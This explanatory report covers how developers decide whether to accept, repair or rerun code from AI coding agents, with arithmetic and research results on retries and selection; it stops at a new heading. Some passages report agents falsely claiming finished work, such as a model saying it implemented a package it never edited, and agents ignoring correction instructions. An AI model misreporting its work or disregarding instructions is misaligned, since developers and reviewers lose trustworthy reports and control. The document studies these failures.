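# Accepting or rejecting code written by AI agents: repeated attempts, review and plausible errors

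## What a coding agent hands back, and where the slot-machine comparison comes from

A coding agent is an AI system that takes a task stated in words, reads the codebase (a program's source files), edits files, runs commands and returns a finished change. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples. An attempt is one complete run of an agent on a task, and it ends in a change that a person can accept or reject. Two attempts at the same task often differ, and a wrong one may look as finished as a correct one. In 2025 a group of engineers at Anthropic compared this way of working to playing a slot machine, and other writers have since used the comparison, not always to make the same point.

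### From a request to merged code

Suppose an online shop's code rounds prices in three files, each with its own copy of the same few lines. A developer wants to refactor the code, which means reorganising it without changing what it does, and types: "Move the price rounding into one shared function and use it everywhere."

The agent has two parts. A language model produces text, including instructions to use tools, and a harness (the program around the model) carries out those instructions and feeds the results back to the model. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes this as a loop of gathering context, taking action and verifying results. Here the agent would search for the rounding code, read the three files, write the shared function, replace the three copies with calls to it and run the project's tests. Tests are small programs that run part of the code on known inputs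 and compare the output with the expected one. If a test fails, the harness passes the error message to the model, the agent edits the code again, and the loop continues until the tests pass or the agent stops for another reason. In the roughly 400,000 Claude Code sessions covered by Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), one user message set off around ten such actions on average and sometimes more than a hundred.

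The developer gets back a diff, the list of lines that the change adds and removes. If it looks right, the developer opens a pull request, which submits the change for review before it enters the team's shared code. This usually starts continuous integration, a service that builds the program and runs all the tests on a clean machine. A colleague then does a code review, which means reading the diff, asking questions or requesting changes, and approving or rejecting the pull request. After approval, someone merges the change into the shared code.

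None of these steps guarantees a correct result. Suppose one of the three copies rounded refunds down on purpose, but the agent's new function rounds everything to the nearest cent. If nobody wrote a test for refunds, every test passes. The diff is short and tidy, and a reviewer who doesn't know about the refund rule has little reason to object.

Developers used to judge much smaller pieces of code. Autocomplete tools such as GitHub Copilot, which appeared in 2021, suggested the rest of a line or a short function as the developer typed. The developer accepted the suggestion with one key, with the surrounding code in view. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a rough timeline of what followed at the company. From 2023 to 2025, staff copied short snippets from chatbots. Agents then began to edit code themselves, sometimes whole files, and by 2026 agents ran code and delegated hours of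 work to other agents. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged.

The changes have grown larger, and so has the share of each change that nobody explicitly asked for. In the sessions Anthropic studied, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, what counts as done) but only about 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write). Developers who open the diff therefore see mostly choices they did not make.

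### Why two attempts at the same task differ

Part of the answer is chance, and the chance is there by design. A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text about as long as a short word. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the software that runs the model converts the scores into probabilities:

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The software then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. The temperature, T, sets how much the draw favours the top-scoring tokens. As T approaches zero, nearly all the probability goes to the highest-scoring token, and at zero the software takes that token without a draw.

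Even at temperature 0, a model does not always give the same answer to the same prompt. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding can depend on the hardware and on how a server groups requests. When two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks. *WatchPoint* (2026), a benchmark of web-development tasks, includes two sets of first attempts by the same model at temperature 0, made under conditions that should not have affected the results. Of 980 tasks, 113 (11.5%) passed in one set and failed in the other. For a second model, the figure was 104 of 820.

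A swapped token matters because the model's earlier output is part of the input for what it writes next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests with tests to check the fixes. They compared runs of the same task token by token and found that they typically diverged within the first 1% of their length. For one model, the median first difference came at token 5 at its usual temperature and token 56 at temperature 0, so the lower setting only delayed the divergence.

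An example from Bjarnason and colleagues shows how a trivial difference grows. The task was to let programmers loop directly over the pages of a paginator in Django, a Python web framework. Two runs at temperature 0 produced the same 93 tokens of reasoning. At the 94th, one run planned to "search" for the relevant class and the other to "check" the source code. The first run then searched only one file, put the new method in the wrong place and broke the program's syntax. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed. Bjarnason and colleagues tested only models with openly available weights, which by late 2026 are well behind the strongest systems. The size of the effect may therefore not carry over to those systems, but the mechanism should, since current agents also build each step on the text of the steps before.

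The request itself also leaves room for attempts to differ. "Use it everywhere" does not settle whether refunds count, what to name the function or where to put it, so the agent has to fill each gap. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, measured how such gaps affect results. They took 48 tasks, wrote a complete version of each and six versions with ambiguous or missing information, and ran five models in four harnesses for a total of 20,160 runs. When the goal was unclear, the share of runs that completed the task fell by 57.2 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask a question that nobody answered. When the constraints were unclear, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that respected the intended constraints fell by 73.0 points. The refund example is of this second kind, because the agent finishes the job but breaks a rule that the request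 left out. *AM-Bench* shows how far results drop when information is missing, which is related to, but not the same as, how much two attempts differ from each other.

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six agent-and-model pairings 52 times under fixed settings. They scored each result by AUC, the chance that the program rates a late flight as more likely to be delayed than a punctual one. Among runs that kept to the task's data rules, the typical standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. A team comparing two pairings on three runs each would have put the weaker one ahead 28 to 44% of the time.

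Some newer models appear to vary less between repeated runs. On *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which agents keep modifying web applications, Claude Fable 5's overall grade had a standard deviation of 0.004 over three repeats, compared with about 0.025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. That grade is an average over 32 applications, so it can stay nearly the same even when the results for individual applications change.

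### Bad luck and repeated error

An attempt can fail for reasons other than run-to-run variation. The success rate, p, is the chance that one attempt at a given task is correct. If p is 0.5, a failed attempt is bad luck and another try may well succeed. If p is close to zero, the agent makes an error nearly every time, and new attempts mostly repeat it.

*Confident and Wrong* (Aman Mehta, 2026) found that models often repeat their errors. Mehta gave four models five runs at each of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and for almost every task either all five runs passed or none did. For 19 of the 50 tasks, GPT-5, a 2025 model, submitted a patch (a proposed fix) on all five runs and every patch failed. Five failures do not prove that p, the chance of success on each run, is zero, since a task with p = 0.2 yields five failures in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Mehta also found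 that the wrong patches for a task resembled one another, which suggests that the agent misread the problem in the same way each time. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because he compared them with patches for other tasks, and two patches for the same bug tend to change the same code anyway.

The balance between luck and repeated error also varies between systems. Bjarnason and colleagues' figures imply that one agent would succeed in all five attempts on 15.5% of tasks and fail in all five on 47.1%. On the remaining 37.4%, the outcome would depend on the attempt. For a stronger agent in the same study, that share was 27.1%.

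*Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (Achint Mehta, 2026) gives a clear example of an error that recurs across attempts. The study collected 90 builds of one web application from a single detailed specification. In one group, 18 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 failed on the first try to package the application in Docker, a standard tool for shipping a program with everything it needs to run. Across the study, the usual causes were a database component that would not compile in a minimal container and a recent change in a web framework. A developer who threw away such a build and asked again would probably have met the same failure. Passing on the error message would have worked better, since corrective prompting fixed every Docker failure in the study.

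### The 2025 document and its one-third figure

The slot-machine comparison became widely known through *How Anthropic teams use Claude Code*, a collection of interviews Anthropic published in mid-2025. The company's data science and machine-learning engineering teams described how they handle merge conflicts (cases where two people have changed the same lines) and refactoring jobs that are too complicated for an editor's macros but too small for their own project. They save the state of the code, let the agent work for 30 minutes, and then either accept the result or start fresh. In their experience, starting fresh often had a better chance of success than trying to correct the agent's mistakes. They estimated a two- to fourfold time saving on routine refactoring.

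Other teams in the same document worked differently. The reinforcement learning engineering team, which used the agent for small and medium-sized features, reported that it succeeded on the first attempt about one-third of the time. They advised trying once with a quick prompt and, if that failed, switching to closer collaboration, with frequent saved checkpoints to fall back on. The API Knowledge team advised colleagues to work iteratively with the agent and not to expect a perfect solution on the first try.

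These reports come from enthusiastic users of one tool, at the company that sells it. The document doesn't include the number of tasks behind the one-third figure or define what counted as working. That figure comes from the RL engineers, and the teams that recommended the slot-machine method gave no success rate. Anthropic's current documentation gives the opposite advice to those teams' for when the first attempt is not right: "you don't start over. You iterate."

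First-attempt results have improved considerably since then, although no later figure measures exactly the same thing. Anthropic uses a Claude model to review records of its staff's sessions, counting a session as successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. By that standard, 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks succeeded in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives approximate figures for easier work from the same data. Between September 2025 and May 2026, success rose from 65% to 90% on routine tasks and from under 40% to over 80% on substantial ones. These rates are probably somewhat high, because session records don't show bugs that surface later.

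In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, people in software occupations reached "verified success" in about 30% of sessions, a figure that is easy to confuse with the old one-third. A session can count as a verified success after any number of corrections, but only if there is hard evidence, such as passing tests or saved work. The user's satisfaction alone is not enough.

Achint Mehta's builds come closest to a controlled measure of first-attempt success, because a person checked each one against the same 14 criteria. Claude Opus 4.6 met all 14 on the first try in 1 of 20 runs. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 5 of 18 runs, and in 16 of 18 at a higher reasoning-effort setting, which makes the model work through more text before it acts. However, with a paragraph about visual design added to the request, only 1 of 6 runs at that higher setting met all the criteria. Six runs are few, but the size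 of the drop is a reason not to treat any first-attempt rate as a fixed property of a model, since the rate also depends on the task and the wording of the request.

### A policy and a warning

The slot-machine comparison now has two meanings. The Anthropic teams that proposed it used it to describe a working policy in which they saved the code, let the agent attempt the task, and then kept the result or threw it away. Saving the code first limits the damage a bad attempt can do to it. Whether another attempt is worthwhile depends on how often attempts succeed and how much work it takes to check them.

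Other writers use the same image to warn that intermittent rewards keep people playing. In *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding*, Rachel Thomas (2026) compares agent-written code that nobody reads to the "losses disguised as wins" of modern slot machines, where a player bets 20 cents, gets 15 back, and hears winning sounds. Thomas argues that large amounts of new code can also feel like a win, even if the developer later finds that the code is faulty or impossible to maintain. LeadDev's *The “just one more prompt” era is here* (2026) applies the phrase to developers who keep prompting late into the night. Thomas relies mainly on analogy and on what developers say about themselves. The essay's one measurement comes from a study by METR, a research nonprofit, in which developers believed that AI tools had made them 20% faster when they were 19% slower. That is evidence that developers misjudged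 their productivity, but it provides little evidence about compulsion.

Both uses of the comparison leave out some differences between a developer and a gambler. A developer can raise the success rate with a clearer request, better tests or a stronger model, whereas a gambler cannot change the machine's odds. A gambler can also tell the result by counting the money, while a developer has to inspect the diff to judge whether the attempt worked, and may get it wrong.

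This leaves the developer with three questions. How should they decide whether to accept an attempt, repair it or start again, and how should they choose among several attempts? How much time and attention does the choice take from the developer and from the colleagues who review the change? What happens when the choice is wrong and incorrect code enters a program that other people rely on?

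## Accept, repair or start again

After reading an agent's attempt, a developer can accept it, repair it or start again. Repair means fixing the code by hand or telling the agent what is wrong with it. Starting again means discarding the change and rerunning the agent, perhaps with a better request. The developer can also write the code without the agent, so the other options aren't worth more effort than that would take.

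### What an accepted attempt costs

The calculation needs two numbers besides the success rate p. Let a be the chance that the developer accepts a correct attempt, and b the chance that they accept an incorrect one. A perfect judge would have a = 1 and b = 0. The chance of accepting any one attempt is

A = pa + (1 − p)b

and the precision of acceptance, the share of accepted attempts that are correct, is

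precision = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose p = 1/3, about the first-attempt rate that one Anthropic team reported in 2025, with a = 0.9 and b = 0.2. These inputs and the times used with them are illustrative. Out of 300 attempts, 100 are correct, and the developer accepts 90 of them. The other 200 are wrong, and the developer accepts 40 of them. The developer therefore accepts 130 attempts (43%), of which 90 (69%) are correct.

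A developer who keeps starting again until an attempt passes needs 1/A attempts on average, here about 2.3. If each attempt takes 25 minutes of the developer's time to write the request, read the diff and try the result, the expected total is about 58 minutes, close to the 60 minutes needed to write the code by hand. However, 31% of the accepted changes are wrong. If each wrong change takes up another two hours later, the average rises by about 37 minutes to 95, and writing by hand clearly takes less of the developer's time.

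With c for the human time per attempt and L for the later cost of a wrong acceptance, the expected total is

(c + (1 − p)bL) / A

Setting this equal to 60 minutes gives the success rate at which the agent breaks even. It is about 0.31 if a wrong acceptance adds no time and 0.56 if it adds two hours. At p = 0.8, closer to the rates Anthropic reported for its staff in 2026, the expected total is 39 minutes. The comparison assumes hand-written code has no bugs, which favours writing by hand, and leaves out the price of running the agent, which favours the agent.

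The developer can use the same quantities to decide whether to accept the current attempt. Accepting it makes sense if the chance that it is wrong, multiplied by L, is less than the time the quickest alternative would take. If that alternative is an hour of writing the code by hand and L is two hours, any attempt that is more likely right than wrong is worth accepting. If L is 20 hours, as it might be for code that charges customers, the developer should be at least 95% sure that the attempt is right.

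### Retrying does not make the accepted code better

Starting again raises the chance of ending up with an accepted change, but that change is no more likely to be correct. On every attempt, the developer accepts a correct change with probability pa and an incorrect one with probability (1 − p)b. The ratio is the same on the first attempt and the tenth, so precision stays at 69% however many attempts the developer throws away. The formula is simpler in odds:

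odds that an accepted attempt is correct = p/(1 − p) × a/b

Precision does not depend on the number of attempts. It improves only if the attempts get better or the developer gets better at telling correct code from incorrect code. For example, halving b to 0.1 would raise precision from 69% to 82%.

Retrying lowers precision when tasks vary in difficulty. In another illustration, 100 easy tasks have p = 0.6, 100 hard ones have p = 0.05, and a and b are unchanged. After one attempt at each task, the developer has accepted 62 changes on the easy tasks, 54 of them correct, and about 24 on the hard tasks, 4 or 5 of them correct. Overall precision is 68%.

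If the developer retries every remaining task until an attempt passes, all 200 tasks end with an accepted change. These changes are correct on 87 of the 100 easy tasks but only 19 of the 100 hard ones, because on the other hard tasks the developer eventually accepts a wrong attempt. Correct changes rise from about 59 to 106 and wrong ones from 27 to 94, so overall precision falls to 53%.

This example assumes that the developer is equally likely to miss an error on every attempt. In practice, errors often recur, as Mehta's repeated runs suggested. A developer who recognises a recurring error will keep rejecting it, leaving the task open, while one who cannot see it will probably accept it the first time. Retrying does the most damage when the wrong attempts contain different errors, because the developer might miss any new one. Comparing several attempts side by side is different, since the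 differences between them can reveal an error.

### The case for starting again

A failed attempt leaves behind changed files and a conversation that the model rereads as it works. Both can carry the mistake into the next attempt. In the online shop, an agent that assumed every price rounds to the nearest cent may have built its plan, its function and its new tests on that assumption. The developer's correction about refunds is then one line among thousands based on the wrong assumption.

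In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) measured this effect in chat models. They split complete requests into pieces and had a simulated user reveal one piece at a time to 15 models. The tasks included Python functions, database queries and arithmetic problems. Average performance was 39% lower than when the models received the whole request at once. On the Python tasks, GPT-4.1's score dropped from 96.6 to 72.6. The models tended to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely on their earlier wrong answers.

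Two of their control conditions are relevant to restarting. In one, the model received all the pieces as a list in a single opening message. In the other, the simulated user revealed the pieces one by one and then restated them all at the end. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 when the pieces came one by one with no restatement, 76.6 with the restatement and 90.9 with the list. The model had the same information in the last two cases, so the 14-point gap comes from the old conversation. Laban and Hayashi therefore advise users to gather everything they have said into one request and take it to a new conversation. The models they tested date from 2024 and 2025, though, and the tasks were short exercises without the test runs a coding agent uses to correct itself.

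*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to a replication on coding agents. The team adapted 75 tasks from existing benchmarks so that a simulated developer opened with a vague request, inspected the agent's files and added requirements over several messages. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks when it had the full request from the start and 26.7% in the interactive version. GPT-5.5 fell from 48.0% to 24.7%, at 3.5 times the cost per task. The team also classified the causes of 287 failures, and about a third of the labels were for requirements that the agent had received earlier but never implemented.

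Some of the drop is an artefact, because the simulated developer never passed on the requirements behind about 12% of the labels. The experiment also did not test having the agent start again halfway with a consolidated request, although the full-request scores suggest what such a restart could achieve once the developer knows everything they want.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models remain capable and that the loss comes from a gap between what users mean and what models infer. They report that a method aimed at this gap greatly reduces it. On this view, a restart helps mainly because it makes the user write a clearer request, and rerunning the old request in a new window would help much less.

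Files left by a failed attempt can mislead an agent even in a new conversation. Li, Liu and colleagues (*SWE-Residual*, 2026) collected 198 failed attempts that an agent had submitted as complete. They gave each one to a second agent with the original request and no indication that anything was wrong. On tasks in code repositories, the five models they tested succeeded 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points less often than when they started from clean files. The success rate of GPT-6 Sol, the best model at continuing old work, fell from 65.6% to 33.5%.

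The inherited changes seem to have been a problem because they were nearly right. The median one passed 98.4% of the hidden tests. Every agent inspected the changes but none discarded them, although they always had that option. Depending on the model, 59 to 88% of the failed runs ended with exactly the same tests failing as at the start. In one run, Gemini 3.8 Flash looked through the inherited code, ran the visible tests and submitted without editing a file. Its closing message began "I have implemented the requested encryption package." Starting from clean files, the same model passed all 11 tests that this submission failed.

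If the files still contain the failed attempt, a new agent will probably build on it, so opening a new session is not enough to start again.

### The case for repair

By the time a developer rejects an attempt, they have already spent time learning which files it changed and where it went wrong. Rechecking the diff after a small fix might take ten minutes, whereas a new attempt produces a new diff that they must read from the beginning.

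Suppose a fresh attempt takes c minutes and succeeds with probability p, a repair round takes r minutes and succeeds with probability s, and the developer can always tell whether the result is correct. If these probabilities stay the same from round to round, getting a correct result takes r/s minutes on average by repairing and c/p by restarting. With c = 25 and p = 1/3, restarting takes 75 minutes on average. If a repair round takes ten minutes, repairing is faster when s is above about 0.13. Repair can therefore be the better choice even when each round is much less likely to succeed than a fresh attempt. However, the assumption that s stays constant is weak, because each failed correction adds more misleading material to the conversation.

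Repair works best when the developer can say what is wrong. In *PAUSE*, Patel, Tan and colleagues (2026) took 223 failed runs of Qwen3-Coder, a small open-weight model, on SWE-bench Verified and resumed each from an intermediate point. With no new information, the agent recovered 9 of the 223. When they flagged a specific part of its reasoning as a possible cause and asked it to reconsider, it recovered 13. With a repair plan written by GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, it recovered 79. With a plan from a second copy of its own model, it recovered only 12, so the content of the plan mattered more than the interruption. The agent ran at temperature 0, which probably made it more likely to repeat itself when it had no plan.

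Patel and colleagues also gave the same GPT-5.6 Sol plans to agents that started from scratch. Those agents solved 81 of the 223 tasks, compared with 79 for the resumed runs, but needed twice as many model calls. Once the agent had a good diagnosis, restarting made little difference to its success.

Discarding an attempt can also throw away correct parts. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, trained a small model to predict which runs would fail, stopped those runs and began new conversations. When the new attempt kept nothing from the old one, the success rate of Qwen3.6-27B rose only from 66.6% to 66.8%. When the new agent could inspect the old edits and choose whether to apply them, the rate rose to 71.8%. The team had considered passing on a written summary, but noticed that long summaries kept the new attempt close to the old reasoning.

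Li and colleagues' agents, by contrast, did worse with old edits than without them. The results probably differ because of how the agents were given the edits. In *SWE-Residual*, the edits were already in the files and looked finished. Wang and colleagues left the edits switched off and described them as an unverified lead from a stopped attempt. A developer who wants to salvage part of a failed attempt can do much the same by saving the old diff separately, resetting the files and telling the agent which parts are sound.

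Clearing only the conversation has given mixed results. In experiments on building whole repositories, *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) found that clearing a single agent's context gave it a faster start and, on one task, closed most of the gap between it and a team of agents. In *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, Jain and Vedam (2026) saw no benefit from dropping the conversation, keeping the files and giving the agent an automatic summary of their state. Their study covered only 19 issues in one Python library, but the result fits the evidence that flawed files alone can mislead an agent.

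### Checkpoints and rewinding

Developers can keep part of an agent's work by returning to a checkpoint, a saved state of the project. They usually use git, which records versions of a project's files. In Anthropic's 2025 interviews, the team that builds Claude Code recommended committing (saving a version) regularly while the agent works, so that developers can undo a later mistake without losing the earlier steps.

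Claude Code also makes checkpoints of its own. As Anthropic's guide to the tool explains, it creates one at every message from the user and copies files before editing them. The rewind command can restore the conversation, the code or both, and each choice suits a different kind of failure:

- Restoring only the code keeps what the agent has learned about the project and removes a bad edit.
- Restoring both suits a misunderstanding that began with a particular message, since it removes the message and everything the agent built on it.
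- Restoring only the conversation keeps good code and drops a discussion that went nowhere.

The experiment by Patel and colleagues is evidence for rewinding. Their resumed agents started from the last recorded reasoning step before the first edit to the source code, rather than from the finished, wrong patch, so they kept their investigation and lost the faulty change. In 500 recorded runs, the typical first edit came 60% of the way through the agent's actions, so rewinding to that point preserves more than half of the work. The researchers report that resuming from an earlier point left the agent with too little evidence for a good plan, while resuming from a later one left it with its own mistaken changes to undo.

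Claude Code's checkpoints cover only the changes that the agent makes with its file-editing tools, so rewinding does not undo a command that deletes a file, installs a package or alters a database. Git can restore a deleted file if it has an earlier version, but it cannot restore the database. For such tasks, the developer needs a backup or a disposable copy of the whole environment. Li and colleagues found a similar loss when the leftovers were installed software and running programs as well as code, with success on those tasks falling by 20.6 to 34.9 points.

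### When to stop

A developer watching an agent work may want to stop a run that looks unpromising, but it is hard to tell early which runs will fail. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, analysed 147,002 recorded runs of open-weight models. They trained several kinds of predictor on the first part of each run, up to 20,000 tokens. By that point, in the largest dataset, the agent had run tests in 88% of the runs still going and edited code in a third. Given one successful and one failed run at the same task, the predictors picked the successful one about half the time, no better than chance.

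Srinivasan and colleagues then calculated what would happen if the agent had 75,000 tokens in total and restarted the worst-scoring half of its runs. In the largest dataset, restarting solved 41.5% of tasks, while letting the first run finish solved 46.2%. Letting it finish solved more tasks at lower cost in 216 of the 224 combinations of settings they tried. A developer who can see the agent editing the wrong part of the program knows more than these predictors did, and has better grounds for stopping a run than a vague sense that it is going badly.

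Even when a warning is accurate, restarting helps only if a fresh attempt is more likely to succeed with the remaining budget than the current one. Jain and Vedam show that an alarm with 90% accuracy can lower overall success by 5 percentage points or raise it by 35, depending on how likely the replacement is to succeed. This range arises, for example, if half of all runs would fail and the alarm flags 90% of those and 10% of the good runs. If replacements never succeed, restarting the wrongly flagged runs lowers overall success by 5 points. If replacements succeed 80% of the time, restarting turns 36 points of failures into successes and loses 1 point of successes, for a net gain of 35.

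Jain and Vedam also prove that no fixed time limit is best for every task. If correct attempts always take 31 minutes, a 30-minute limit discards all of them. If attempts either succeed within 30 minutes or never do, it is best to stop at 30 minutes and try again. The half-hour runs in Anthropic's slot-machine method therefore suit tasks that the agent usually finishes in that time.

Whether to stop after a series of failed attempts is a separate decision, and the evidence on it is stronger. Srinivasan and colleagues found that attempts at the same task mostly ended the same way. They measured this with the intraclass correlation, which is near 0 when the task makes no difference to the outcome and 1 when all attempts at a task have the same result. It was 0.71 or higher in all four datasets, so a failed attempt is a sign that the next one will fail too.

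The earlier mixture of easy and hard tasks shows how quickly such evidence builds up. A developer who does not know which kind of task they have can update their estimate after each rejection with Bayes' rule. They can then ask what another attempt is worth. Let M be the cost of writing the code by hand. A correct acceptance saves M, a wrong one saves M now and costs L later, and a rejection saves nothing. Another attempt pays if

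paM + (1 − p)b(M − L) > c

where p is now the updated chance that the next attempt is correct. The table uses illustrative values of four hours for M and eight hours for L.

| Attempts rejected so far | Chance that the task is hard | Chance that the next attempt is correct | Precision if the developer accepts it | Expected saving, before the 25 minutes it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% | 68% | 38 minutes |
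| 1 | 67% | 23% | 58% | 13 minutes |
| 2 | 80% | 16% | 46% | −6 minutes |
| 3 | 89% | 11% | 36% | −19 minutes |

With these inputs, the first attempt is worth making, but a second is not unless the developer changes something. More attempts would be justified if reviews took less effort or the task were larger. The exact cut-off matters less than the trend. After each rejection, the next attempt is less likely to be correct, and an accepted attempt is more likely to contain an error that the review missed.

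Anthropic's guide advises developers to correct an agent as soon as it goes off track. After two failed corrections on the same issue within one session, they should clear the conversation and write a better request that includes what they have learned. The guide claims that this "almost always" works better than a long session full of corrections, but gives no data. The limit of two is a rule of thumb, though studies of failing agents support having some limit. *Wink* (2026) found that when agents failed to recover after being told to change course, the most common reason was that they disregarded the instructions (37% of cases). *Failure as a Process* (2026) found that in 82% of failed recoveries, the agent kept running without real progress. Repeatedly fixing the wrong cause accounted for 39% of the wasted work, more than any other pattern. That study recommends questioning the diagnosis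 once a recovery runs much longer than successful ones usually do.

Agents sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the task. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) made agents' tools fail for two calls. In 10 of 816 runs, the agent gave up and returned an empty patch, although it could still have completed the repair. After a failure like that, the developer has good reason to run the same request again. An agent's report that it has finished is also poor evidence that it solved the task. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, cites a model that submitted work in every trial but solved only 44% of them.

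Once the developer stops retrying, the way the attempts failed suggests what to change. If they all made the same mistake, the request probably lacks a fact, or the agent has misread the code in a way it will repeat. If the agent interpreted the task differently each time, the request is probably too vague. For larger features, Anthropic suggests having the agent interview the developer and write down the requirements, then starting the work in a new session. Other options are to split the task, try a stronger model or write the difficult part by hand. In the online shop, if two attempts both round refunds to the nearest cent, that is a reason to add a sentence about refunds to the request and a test that checks a refund.

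## Choosing among several attempts

In a method called best-of-N, a developer runs the same task several times in parallel and keeps the best result, rather than retrying after each rejection. Parallel attempts take little longer than a single one, and mistakes in one don't carry over to the others. The developer can also compare several finished versions. However, running the agent costs several times as much, and a person or a program has to pick the best result.

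### At least one correct, or all of them

The usual measure for repeated attempts is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The chance that all k attempts are correct is p^k, which researchers often write as pass^k. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) credits this measure to τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark for agents that use tools and talk to users. At p = 1/3 and k = 3, pass@k is 70% and pass^k is 4%.

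Jarmak advises teams to choose the measure whose definition of failure fits how they use the agent. Pass@k fits a developer who will look at every attempt and recognise a correct one. The all-k figure fits an agent that updates a project's dependencies every night without anyone choosing among the results, since one bad run is enough to cause trouble. Neither measure gives the chance that the attempt a developer picks is correct. With three attempts, a random pick is right 33% of the time, and a selector that always finds a correct attempt when there is one is right 70% of the time, so a useful selector falls between those rates.

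In practice p is unknown, and researchers estimate pass@k from n recorded attempts, of which c were correct:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of k-sized groups with no correct attempt. Suppose two of five attempts were correct. Of the ten possible pairs, three contain no correct attempt, which gives a pass@2 of 0.7. One pair contains two correct attempts, so the estimate for all-k success, C(c, k) / C(n, k), is 0.1. Putting the observed rate of 2/5 into the first formula would give a pass@2 of 0.64. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the source of the estimator, shows that this shortcut underestimates pass@k on average.

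The estimate must be made for each task and then averaged, because failures cluster on hard tasks. In *Kozuchi Agent*, Bahrami, Kimura and colleagues (2026) ran an agent built on a small open-weight model eight times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A single run solved 67.7% of the tasks on average. At least one run succeeded on 408 tasks (82%), and all eight succeeded on 234 (47%). If every task had the same 67.7% success rate, at least one run would succeed on nearly all of them, and all eight would succeed on about 4%. The choice of attempt mattered only on the 174 tasks where some runs succeeded and others failed. All eight runs failed on the remaining 92.

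### The ceiling set by an imperfect filter

The simplest selector is a filter that passes or fails each attempt, followed by a random choice among those that pass. With A for the chance that any one attempt passes, and precision as defined earlier, the chance of ending up with a correct change after N attempts is

precision × (1 − (1 − A)^N)

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves this formula for a single task. The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, so the result cannot exceed the precision. Suppose p = 1/3 and the filter is a test suite that passes every correct attempt and 20% of the incorrect ones. Then A is 0.47 and the precision is 71%.

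| Attempts | At least one is correct | All are correct | The chosen one is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 70% | 4% | 61% |
| 8 | 96% | 0.02% | 71% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | nearly 0% | 71% |

Eight attempts almost always include a correct one, yet the random choice is wrong 29% of the time. Retrying one attempt at a time has the same maximum success rate. In simulations on programming-contest problems, Iyengar found that stopping at the first pass succeeded about as often as running every attempt and used 5 to 25% less of the budget. With a pass/fail filter, parallel runs therefore only shorten the wait, and getting better code requires a selector that compares the attempts.

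Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed the limits of repeated attempts on short Python exercises. They generated at least 200 solutions per task on one benchmark and 50 on another, kept those that passed the benchmark's original tests, and checked them against a much larger hidden test suite. Even with unlimited retries, several weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, a leading model of the time.

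They also calculated how many attempts to allow if accepting a wrong solution does four times as much harm as accepting a correct one does good. For all four models in that comparison, the best number was five or fewer, even if computing was free. This is because the tasks were a mixture of easy and hard ones, which also lowered precision in the earlier retrying example. The models are obsolete, but the effect does not depend on their age.

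A filter's error rate also depends on which model wrote the code. Iyengar compared 17 models on one of the same benchmarks and found that the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong solutions by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Stronger models produce fewer wrong solutions, but those are more likely to get past the tests. A team should therefore measure its filter's error rate again after switching models.

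### Comparing selectors on the same attempts

In *A Single Patch Is Not Enough*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied a range of selectors to the same published patches. The patches came from six repair systems for the 500 Python tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and from seven systems for 300 tasks in other languages. Only the selector marked in the table could use test results.

| How the final patch was produced | Python tasks solved (of 500) | Other tasks solved (of 300) |
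|---|---|---|
| Random choice (expected) | 388 | 212 |
| Most common identical patch | 384 | 217 |
| Same vote, after existing tests removed failing patches | 392 | 222 |
| Model judge picks one | 396 | 214 |
| Patch with the most wording in common with the others | 403 | 219 |
| The team's own selector, based on shared files and edits | 421 | 230 |
| The same selector, then combining repeated edits | 426 | 236 |
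| Model writes a merged patch | 317 | 183 |
| Perfect choice among the submitted patches | 443 | 263 |

The best single system solved 396 and 218 of these tasks. A team that already knew which system was best would have gained little or nothing from several of the selectors. The patches came from different systems, so the results may not apply to repeated runs of one agent, which tend to share more errors.

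### Existing tests and new ones

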